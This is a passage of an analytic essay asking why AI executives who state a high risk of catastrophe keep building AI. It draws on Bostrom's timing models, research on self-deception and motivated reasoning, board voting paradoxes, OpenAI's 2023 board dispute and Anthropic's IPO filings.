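The best wait also depends on other assumptions about what people want. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people discount the future at 3 percent a year, and drops to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now. Bostrom then assumes that people care less about each additional year of life, which brings the wait back up to about a year. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

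Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarizing the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* (2026), noted that critics might compare this advice to telling someone to catch a falling knife, since the pause has to come at exactly the right moment. Until that pause, an executive following Bostrom's plan would look just like a reckless one.

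People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so healthy and comfortable executives should want a later launch than most people do, unless they care about something besides their own future well-being.

Bostrom says his models don't imply any policy by themselves. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his suggests that concern for existing people may be only one part of a more plausible ethical view. An executive whose ethics had other parts could reach a very different answer about whether the risk is worth accepting.

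### Counting future generations

In a much earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. He estimated that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of humanity's possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. On this view, reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

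If safety research cut the risk by a tenth each year, lowering it from 25 percent to 1 percent would take about 31 years. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should wait that long, and longer if the risk is still falling noticeably, though someone who counts only existing people should stop waiting much sooner. An executive who gives future generations equal weight but builds now must believe that waiting wouldn't help, for instance because others would build anyway.

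Bostrom's two papers are compatible. In 2003 he had already written that anyone who cares mainly about people alive today should balance safety against speed, since a safe technology that arrives too late can't save those people.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 if AI doesn't affect death rates, because there is more to lose. But it raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 if AI halves death rates, because all later generations would live longer too. Accepting a 91 percent risk is justified only because Jones's planner must adopt AI now or never. If humanity can wait, later generations can have the longer lives without the extra risk.

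### Discounting

An executive may care less about harms that are further in the future. Someone with a discount rate of 5 percent a year gives a harm ten years away about 61 percent of the weight of the same harm today. Someone with a rate of 20 percent gives it about 16 percent.

Without discounting, an executive who puts the risk at 25 percent should build only if catastrophe would be less than three times as bad as success would be good. Suppose the rewards come immediately and any catastrophe comes in ten years. An annual discount rate of 5 percent then raises the limit from three to about five, and a rate of 20 percent raises it to about 19. If the rewards are also ten years away, discounting shrinks both sides equally and the limit stays at three. Discounting therefore helps much more to explain the conduct of someone who wants money or fame soon than of someone who is waiting for a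 cure for aging.

For a person who wants a long life, discounting future years can be a reason not to build. She would be risking the next 40 years, which she cares about most, for years that come after them. At a discount rate of 3 percent, success would have to add about 47 years to her life to justify a 25 percent risk, compared with 13 if she didn't discount. At 5 percent, even living forever would justify a risk of only about 14 percent.

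Bostrom likewise finds that when superintelligence only lengthens life, a higher discount rate always favors a later launch. A higher rate favors an earlier launch only if superintelligence would also make life much better, because then impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement.

People's discount rates also aren't always constant. Bostrom describes someone who resolves to go swimming but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50 percent a minute. He worries that humanity might put off launching superintelligence forever in the same way. An executive who sincerely planned to pause at the last stage could put off the pause for the same reason.

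### Freedom, successors, money and glory

Some goals have little to do with health or prosperity. Amodei wants democracies to have the most powerful AI before authoritarian states do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he admits that this goal is in "genuine tension" with taking time to build AI carefully, and that democracies could use the same AI against their own citizens.

How much risk this goal justifies depends on how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. Suppose that racing ahead carries a 25 percent risk of extinction, while holding back carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and a 30 percent risk of a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Someone who thinks such a dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction should be indifferent, because 10 plus half of 30 is 25. Someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad as extinction should race, and someone who thinks it would be a tenth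 as bad should hold back. All three could agree on every probability, though they might still give different figures for p(doom), since some people count permanent dictatorship as doom.

A few people would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. Häggström calls them AI successionists in *Full speed ahead!*. For them, human extinction could be a good outcome if the machines that replaced us had lives worth living, so a 25 percent chance of it might be no reason to stop. This view probably doesn't explain the conduct of the best-known executives. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement calling for the world to reduce the risk of extinction, and Musk describes extinction as AI going bad.

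An executive might also want to be the person who builds superintelligence. Bostrom lists "glory, profit, influence" among the personal reasons someone might have for speeding up AI. Glory differs from most other benefits because she loses it if a rival builds superintelligence first. If she is sure that others would build it anyway, she should expect most of the resulting cures to come even without her company, but she would get the glory only if her company were first.

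She also wouldn't hold herself responsible for the whole 25 percent risk, only for whatever her company adds to it. If it adds a tenth of a percentage point, she is weighing glory against about eight million expected deaths instead of two billion. Most people would still consider that a terrible trade, but it is easier to imagine an ambitious person making it, especially if she doesn't calculate the expected deaths.

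The history of the companies fits this motive. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence to benefit humanity, that OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn distrusted OpenAI. People who wanted to be first would have acted this way, but so would people who thought the existing companies were dangerous.

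### What is known about the executives' own goals

Amodei has given personal reasons for wanting AI soon. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later the cure rate was roughly 95 percent, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. In September 2026, Amodei added that he had survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years earlier.

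This is better evidence of what he wants than a general remark about curing disease, because someone with these experiences would plausibly care about a delay of even a few years. It fits the values in Bostrom's 2026 paper well. In the same essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That also fits these values, because someone who counted only existing people, started from a 25 percent risk and expected such rapid progress on safety would choose a delay of about that length. A person who gave future generations equal weight would want to keep waiting if more time could reduce the risk further. But Amodei may have asked for a year or two because he thought it was all he could get.

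We can't infer from his father's death how likely he thinks catastrophe is, because a son who lost his father this way might build AI whether he believed the risk was 25 percent or 1 percent.

The clearest evidence about money is a pledge by Anthropic's co-founders to donate 80 percent of their wealth. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that all of them had made it, and that employees had separately pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. Fortune (2026) confirms that all seven co-founders made the pledge. Amodei presented it as a response to the inequality that AI may cause, not to the risk of catastrophe. When he announced it, he didn't give a deadline, name any recipients or say what would bind the founders to it.

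If they keep the promise, personal luxury is probably not their main reason for building AI. But a founder with $10 billion would keep $2 billion, and giving away the other $8 billion brings influence and admiration. A founder who wanted to do as much good as possible through philanthropy would also have a reason to make the company more valuable. The pledge covers only wealth, although Amodei wrote in the same essay that those leading the AI boom should be "willing to give away both their wealth and their power".

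Häggström thinks that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. His main evidence is the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he thinks Amodei casts himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future. A rousing last paragraph is weak evidence of a person's motives, and Häggström had warned in his 2025 paper that speculating about other people's psychology is "fraught". According to Lichtenberg, Amodei angrily denied a related charge, telling the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that it was an "outrageous lie" that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. His denial doesn't settle the question either, because someone driven by glory would deny it too.

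### Risking other people's lives

An executive who believes the risk is 25 percent and builds anyway may therefore be consistent, so her conduct doesn't prove that she disbelieves her own number. But consistency doesn't justify what she does, because people can also act consistently on bad values, like a robber who values money above his victims' lives.

The most direct moral objection is that the people at risk haven't agreed to it. Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with two family members when the driver approaches an opening drawbridge and asks you whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing you and your family members. You would say no. The benefits of AI are far larger than five minutes, but AI puts far more people at risk, and its developers, unlike the taxi driver, haven't asked them.

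Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same weakness. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but an AI company would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess, not a survey result, but if he is right, an executive can't defend a 25 percent risk by saying that people would accept it.

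Even people who have thought hard about the question set very different limits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI, and put his own at 2 percent. He would accept that much partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

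Häggström proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later essay he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He recognizes that requiring everyone's consent would go too far, because if each person had a veto, nobody could carry out a large project that affected strangers.

One reply is that delay also harms people who didn't agree to it. A patient dying of a disease that AI could soon cure has no say in whether to wait. This is a good reason to count the patient's interests, and by Bostrom's figures there are very many such patients. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and a healthy 20-year-old who dies in an AI catastrophe loses decades she would otherwise have had. The reply also doesn't show that a chief executive should be the one to decide between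 them.

Amodei partly accepts the objection. He wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would allow more time for public debate. But Häggström is asking for society to have a say in whether companies should build AI at all, not only in how people use it.

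## Believing a risk without acting on it

Helen, the imaginary head of an AI company, tells an audience on Monday that the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent. On Tuesday she approves the training of a larger model without thinking about that figure. This is compartmentalization, holding a belief in one setting while acting in another as if one did not hold it.

At least three mechanisms could explain Helen's conduct that week. Her belief may be fragmented, so that it guides what she says to audiences but not what she approves. She may have distorted one of her beliefs through motivated reasoning, reaching a conclusion partly because she wanted it to be true. Or she may believe everything she said on Monday and tell herself that the outcome isn't her responsibility, which psychologists call moral disengagement. These mechanisms look much the same from outside, but a remedy for one may not work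 on the others.

### Beliefs in separate compartments

In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own past beliefs. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he had never used all three beliefs at once. Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been in fragments, each consistent in itself and each active in different situations.

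Robert Stalnaker built the same idea into a theory of belief. On his view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would serve your goals if it were true. A person can have different dispositions in different kinds of situations, so there may be no single answer to whether Helen believes the risk is 25 percent. She could believe it when she advises a senator but not when she approves a budget. Andy Egan later argued that some fragmentation is useful because our sources of belief are unreliable, and applying every new belief everywhere would spread the mistaken ones.

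A p(doom) is a good candidate for a belief that has little effect on the rest of a person's thinking and conduct, since people get it from arguments and not from experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suspect that some AI leaders hold it this way. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen can "come unglued". They contrast such a belief with the kind that makes you look for traffic before crossing a street.

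A merely fragmented belief should be easy to correct, because the person has no motive to resist the correction. When Lewis considered his three beliefs together, he immediately revised them, deciding that the street and the railroad both ran northeast to southwest. If Helen's board required her to begin every approval with her estimate of how much the new model adds to the risk, and fragmentation were the only problem, she would hesitate. Signing anyway after writing down a large number would need a different explanation.

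By this test, fragmentation is a poor explanation for the conduct of the best-known executives. Interviewers keep asking them about the danger and their companies together, and Amodei has written long essays connecting the two. Fragmentation is more plausible for an engineer or an investor who seldom has to think about both at once.

Saying different things to different audiences is also weak evidence of fragmentation, because someone with a single settled belief can still choose what to mention to each audience. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* points out that Altman, who had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, spoke to Congress in 2023 about privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity instead.

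### Beliefs that bend toward one's own side

Much of the evidence that a role can change a belief comes from experiments with a mock lawsuit. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review these experiments, which they ran with colleagues, in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. In the lawsuit, a motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000. Two students play the parties, and each knows that both have read the same 27 pages about the case. Before negotiating, each privately guesses how much a judge awarded and is rewarded for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'.

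The order of events matters. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a version of the experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the case and others only after reading it and making their guess. The idea was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of the information.

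If the same is true of AI executives, someone who settled on a p(doom) before having a company to run should have a less biased estimate. Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, years before he founded Anthropic. But he could only estimate how Anthropic affects the risk once he was planning or running it.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) removed most of the bias. They gave the case to 98 business students and asked half to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before guessing. This cut the average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because people who were told expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune. Knowing about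 motivated reasoning may therefore not protect an executive from it.

People also persuade themselves when they expect to persuade others. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people an intelligence test, then told half of the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face interviews that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a group of four, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Those who expected to persuade someone put their chance at 62 percent on average, and the others put theirs at 57.8 percent. Leaving out one unusual participant makes this difference statistically insignificant, but a second experiment, with 400 people, found a larger gap, 60.8 percent against 54.4.

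When partly random feedback raised participants' confidence by 1 percentage point, employers' estimates of their chances also rose, by about 0.3 points. In a separate experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others looked for information in ways that made good news about themselves more likely. The head of an AI company spends much of her time persuading investors, recruits and governments, so she has a motive to convince herself and practice in doing so.

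Students in a laboratory may be unusually easy to sway, and with professionals it is hard to tell whether the role shaped the belief. Practicing lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean toward their own side, but Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so they may have joined a side because they already believed in it. Someone may likewise found an AI company because of beliefs she already held.

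Debating tournaments avoid this problem because the organizers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. After 15 minutes of preparation without any research, the debaters judged how likely various factual statements were to be true, such as that more than 35 percent of Britons surveyed thought Europe's passport-free zone had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms.

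Before the debate, debaters on opposite sides differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 on who would win. After an hour of hearing each other's arguments, the gaps were 5 and 8 points. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The more experienced debaters were about half as biased on the facts, but just as biased about who would win. The tournament's judges predicted both gaps fairly well, so the bias persists even though the community knows about it.

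These effects are about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues also report that other researchers who repeated an earlier version of the mock lawsuit found an effect about half the original size. So the bias is real, but the largest estimates probably exaggerate it.

If debaters on both sides moved equally far from a neutral view, each moved 3 or 4 points. A shift of that size in Helen's p(doom), from 25 percent to 21, would hardly matter. But Maya's case for building rested on her belief that her firm lowered the risk by 4 points, and a bias no larger than a debater's could have produced that entire difference. Years of defending a company may bias a belief more than 15 minutes of preparation, although an executive also hears from far more critics.

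One might expect motivated reasoning to produce a p(doom) below 25 percent, so if Amodei's or Musk's reasoning is motivated, the bias is more likely to be in their views of what their own company contributes. But a high p(doom) can also be flattering, because it makes the speaker's work seem momentous. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives talked about the end of the world in 2015 partly because it made them seem visionary in certain circles and attracted funding.

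### How denial spreads among colleagues

In a 2013 paper on groupthink, the economist Roland Bénabou modeled how denial can spread through an organization. The people in his model care about what happens to them and about how they feel while they wait for it. Accepting bad news helps them make better decisions, but it also makes them dread the outcome.

In a simplified version, Tom works for Helen and has seen a worrying test result. He expects to lose 2 units of well-being in an accident, plus 1 more for every colleague in denial, because those colleagues push ahead and make the accident worse. If he accepts the result, he also suffers dread equal to half the loss he expects. If he explains it away, he avoids the dread but makes bad decisions that will lower his well-being by another 3 units.

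If none of Tom's colleagues is in denial, facing the facts causes him 1 unit of dread, which is less than 3, so he faces them. If ten are in denial, the dread is 6 units and he goes into denial too. The tipping point is four colleagues. A group of people like Tom could therefore settle into either shared realism or shared denial on the same evidence.

Denial spreads here because it harms others. If his colleagues' overconfidence helped Tom, for instance by making them work harder on a sound product, his prospects would improve as more of them became overconfident. The truth would then be easier for him to face, and he would be less likely to deny it. Bénabou also shows that both realism and denial tend to pass down a hierarchy, because employees' prospects depend heavily on what their leaders do.

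An AI company fits the harmful case well, because colleagues who ignore a danger make an accident more likely and a junior employee can do little about it. An employee with little power also loses less by denying the danger. If Tom's own decisions mattered less, so that he lost only 1 unit through denial, a single colleague in denial would be enough to make him deny the danger too.

The model shows only that shared denial could occur at an AI company. If it does occur, employees' risk estimates should move toward their leaders' after they join. But candidates also choose companies whose views they share, which could explain agreement between employees and leaders too. People at Anthropic can't all be denying the danger itself, since Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent while leading a team there. A shared belief that the company is making things better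 would be easier to maintain, and Zarkesh's letter described something close to this.

### Explaining away responsibility

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without feeling that they have broken their own moral standards. They may give the act a milder name, compare it with something worse, play down the damage, or shift responsibility to someone else or to a group. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants set the strength of electric shocks they believed other people would receive, and they chose stronger shocks when they shared the responsibility than when it was theirs alone.

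None of this requires a false estimate of the risk. Musk gave what sounds like an example in 2025, when he said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make the film *Terminator* real. He said he then realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not", so he could only choose between being a spectator and a participant. If he did hold back for years, his fear was affecting his conduct, which is some evidence that he believed in the danger. He says he changed course because he saw his own role differently.

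Musk's argument resembles Maya's, but she claims that her firm lowers the risk, while he claims only that xAI makes no difference to whether AI gets built. Even if he is right, xAI could still add to the risk. Someone who took the argument seriously would want to know how much it adds, while someone who used the argument mainly to feel less responsible would have no reason to find out.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described a more extreme way of living with such work. In *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), based partly on interviews with former Nazi doctors, he asked how men trained to heal could take part in mass murder at Auschwitz. His answer was "doubling", in which a doctor formed a second self that belonged to the camp and did its work, while his earlier self remained a decent husband and father. Lifton and Eric Markusen later applied the idea to people who designed nuclear weapons and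 planned for their use.

Doubling combines fragmentation with moral disengagement, because the second self exists to keep the first from feeling guilty. The comparison with AI is very limited, because the doctors at Auschwitz knew they were killing people, whereas an AI executive is taking a risk she hopes will turn out well.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied nuclear weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California in the late 1980s. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he was wary of the common view among opponents of nuclear weapons that such scientists were in denial. Many had thought about the ethics of their work and justified it by deterrence, saying they built the weapons so that nobody would use them. Newcomers learned this outlook from colleagues and from the laboratory's routines. Nuclear tests played a large part, because a successful test made the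 scientists feel they could control the weapons.

Gusterson's fieldwork suggests that people whose beliefs seem to conflict with their work may be following a coherent argument that the observer rejects, so diagnosing them from a distance is risky. Amodei's case for building AI may be another example. But fieldwork can't show whether the weapons scientists would have found deterrence so convincing if they had worked elsewhere, because a motivated belief can be sincere and consistent with everything else a person thinks.

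### Yudkowsky and Soares's account

Yudkowsky and Soares combine several of these mechanisms in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. They think there is some truth in the cynical explanation that each person expects someone else to build the technology anyway and would like to be rich in the meantime, but that it makes people sound too calculating. They point out that inventors have often harmed themselves with their own work. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe.

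They also think that AI researchers have grown used to enormous risks. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage estimates of catastrophe. For more than two decades, anesthesiologists accepted a death rate over a hundred times higher than today's, apparently because it looked good by the standards of medicine. An anesthesiologist of that period could have quoted the death rate accurately. Getting used to a risk can raise the level at which a person would stop without changing her estimate of it.

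Yudkowsky and Soares also point to optimism, since people who start bold companies tend to overrate their chances. They compare an AI executive who gives a 20 percent chance of disaster to a first-time bridge builder who gives a 20 percent chance of delays, and suspect that both choose a number to admit some risk without alarming anyone. In their view, the true risk is much higher, so executives who sincerely believe their figures have deceived themselves.

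They also argue that some AI leaders never absorbed what they were saying. Their example is Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably destroy the world, but that there would be "great companies" first. They find no grief or horror in the remark, an absence they describe with Caplan's phrase "missing mood". This is suggestive, but surgeons and soldiers also talk calmly about death, and a joke made on stage is weak evidence of what the speaker feels in private.

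Their last suggestion is that people who fully accepted the danger in 2015 didn't start AI companies, so those who did had found a way to think it would be fine. This requires no self-deception. If a hundred people had considered founding one, with p(doom)s ranging from 1 to 90 percent, and only those below 25 percent had gone ahead, the founders would be optimistic even if nobody had changed their mind. Selection predicts that founders were already more optimistic than their peers before they had a stake, while motivated reasoning predicts that they became more optimistic afterward.

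Yudkowsky and Soares have some firsthand knowledge, since they spoke with Altman and Musk before the founding of OpenAI and with Amodei before he joined it. But they are committed opponents of the companies' work, and they present much of their account as guesswork. They add, correctly, that nobody needs to know executives' motives to decide whether AI is dangerous. Those motives still matter to anyone who wants to treat the executives' estimates as expert evidence.

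### Whether self-deception can explain anything at all

The fact that Helen builds isn't enough to show that she is deceiving herself, because this kind of explanation can be made to fit whatever an executive does. If she slows down a little, we can say she is partly deceiving herself, and if she says she has examined her motives and found them sound, we can say a self-deceived person would say the same. But the three mechanisms imply different outcomes when her circumstances change.

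| Mechanism | What happens to her estimates | What should change her conduct | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented belief | They stay the same, but she doesn't use them | Having to state them when she decides | She states them, sees what they imply, and goes ahead |
| Motivated reasoning | They move toward what suits her | Listing the weaknesses in her own case | They stay the same when her role or stake changes |
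| Moral disengagement | They stay the same | Making the decision plainly hers alone | She accepts full responsibility and goes ahead |

A company could test its own staff for motivated reasoning. Employees would anonymously estimate how much the company raises or lowers the risk, once before a large change in the value of their shares and once after. If the estimates of those with the most to gain shifted no further in the company's favor than the estimates of those with little to gain, that would count against motivated reasoning. A researcher could also show employees of two companies the same safety report, randomly choosing which company's name appears on it. If they judged the report the same way under either name, that would also count against bias. Economists have used bankers' purchases of their own homes for a similar purpose.

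Even when people are paid for accurate answers, their answers can mislead if they care about the outcome for other reasons. In Tsakas's example of the paralyzed man's wife, a leading specialist who sees all her information puts her husband's chance of recovery at 10 percent, while her bets imply 90 percent. The gap could come from wishful thinking, or from her valuing money more if he recovers. Her answers to the questions about the drug trial can distinguish these explanations. If they also imply 90 percent, wishful thinking has distorted her belief, but if they imply 10 percent, she agrees with the specialist and her bets reflect how she values money.

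Another of Tsakas's examples is the head of a drug company who has a stake in how many patients recover, but not in how old the recovered patients are. Safety tests could play the same role for Helen. Suppose an outside laboratory is about to run 1,000 tests on her new model, half of them on coding and half on conversation. Helen wants the model to pass, but let's assume she doesn't care which kind of test any given failure comes from. The laboratory pays her for accurate answers to two questions: what share of the failed tests will be coding tests, and what share of the passed ones? Say she answers 80 percent and 45 percent. If *x* is the share of all tests that she expects the model to fail, then

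0.80 × *x* + 0.45 × (1 − *x*) = 0.50

so *x* is about 14 percent. To find out whether a stake bends such beliefs, the laboratory could give the same documents to many employees and randomly ask half of them to prepare the case for releasing the model and half the case against. If both groups' answers implied about 14 percent, their roles hadn't affected their beliefs. If the first group's implied 8 percent and the second's 20, they had.

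The method needs many people, because a small error in one person's answers can change the estimate noticeably. If Helen had said 47 percent instead of 45, her answers would have implied a failure rate of 9 percent. People also don't always revise their beliefs as probability theory requires, so Tsakas suggests measuring how they revise them on separate tasks with known odds and correcting for it. And because Helen can't be in both groups, the experiment could show that a role shifts the beliefs of people like her, but not how much it has shifted hers.

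## Why a company's conduct may not show its chief executive's beliefs

Helen could consistently believe that the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, use that estimate in every decision and still fail to slow her company down, because other people also decide what it does. The board can outvote her, a contract she signed years ago can limit her options, or she can be replaced by someone less worried.

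### Three directors and one vote

Suppose Alma, a chief executive, sits on a board with Boris and Clara. They agree that the company should slow down if the risk of catastrophe is high and slowing down would reduce it.

| Director | The risk is high | Our slowing would reduce it | So we should slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

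A majority accepts each claim, yet a majority votes against slowing, even though nobody has reasoned badly. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this paradox in courts. Most judges on a panel may agree that a contract existed, and most may agree that the defendant broke it, yet most may still rule for the defendant. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure, whether majority voting or another, can guarantee a consistent set of group views if it gives every member equal weight and settles every claim in the same way.

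This company is carrying on even though its board believes neither that the risk is low nor that slowing down is useless. Alma in particular rejects both views but lost the vote. An observer might wrongly infer either view from the company's conduct.

The outcome also depends on what the directors vote on. If they voted on the two claims and then did whatever the answers implied, the same three people would slow the company. But Boris, who opposes slowing, could prevent that by voting that the risk is low although he believes it is high, so even the minutes might not show what he thinks.

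Agreement gets harder as the number of claims grows. If 80 percent of a large group accept each of four claims, and accepting one claim makes nobody more likely to accept another, only 41 percent accept all four. A decision to stop building AI depends on about four claims, so a company could fail to stop even if each one had majority support among its leaders.

People other than the chief executive also shape a company's public statements. In the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company also acknowledged this concern "within our organization". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal company. Companies write prospectuses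 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither the warning nor its mildness is much evidence of how likely Amodei thinks a catastrophe is. Google DeepMind once went further than playing down the danger, according to Vishal Maini, a former employee. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, quotes him recalling that when he joined, nobody at any level could talk publicly about the possibility of human extinction.

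### OpenAI's board against its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The directors had the legal power to dismiss him and owed investors no duty to maximize profits. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

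Later accounts mostly attribute Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust, though many people assumed at the time that the directors had acted out of fear of what OpenAI was building. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in spring 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. If so, the loss of trust was hard to separate from safety, because a board can't act on its worries about risk if it doesn't know how the company is handling that risk.

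Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a similar account under oath in May 2026. According to Dupré, she testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth. Her testimony was part of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form. A jury rejected the lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict didn't settle whether Murati's account was right, and she now runs her own AI company. But if a model did skip its review in this way, an outsider who treated the release as OpenAI's considered judgment would be wrong about most of the people responsible for it.

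Altman's return suggests that he had more control over OpenAI than its directors did, but it doesn't show that he could have stopped the company. The employees who supported him were defending someone who would keep building and raising the value of their shares. If he had announced that work would end because the risk was too high, they might have left for Microsoft without him.

### Investors, staff, customers and contracts

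Anthropic's constraints are the easiest to study because the company had to describe them to investors. Most of the money it has promised is for computing power. In an amended filing of November 10, it put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) breaks the total down: $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. At least $276.2 billion goes to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

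Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its compute suppliers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If it slowed its research and customers moved to a rival's better model, it would lose the income that pays for its compute contracts.

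The companies that supply the computing power have other kinds of influence. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers, distributors and competitors. A chief executive who wanted to slow down would have to deal with them in all these roles.

Employees' wealth depends on the company's progress too. Dina (2026) reports in *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* that they could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee who held $10 million in shares and sold 10 percent that day would still lose $4.5 million if a slowdown then halved the price. Some researchers have given up their equity, but a chief executive who wanted to slow down would also need the cooperation of the many who haven't.

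Still, these constraints are looser than one might expect from a figure of $900 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total, nearly a quarter, was conditional or came with a right to terminate. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash in late October at $131 billion, almost twice what falls due in the first year. The share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

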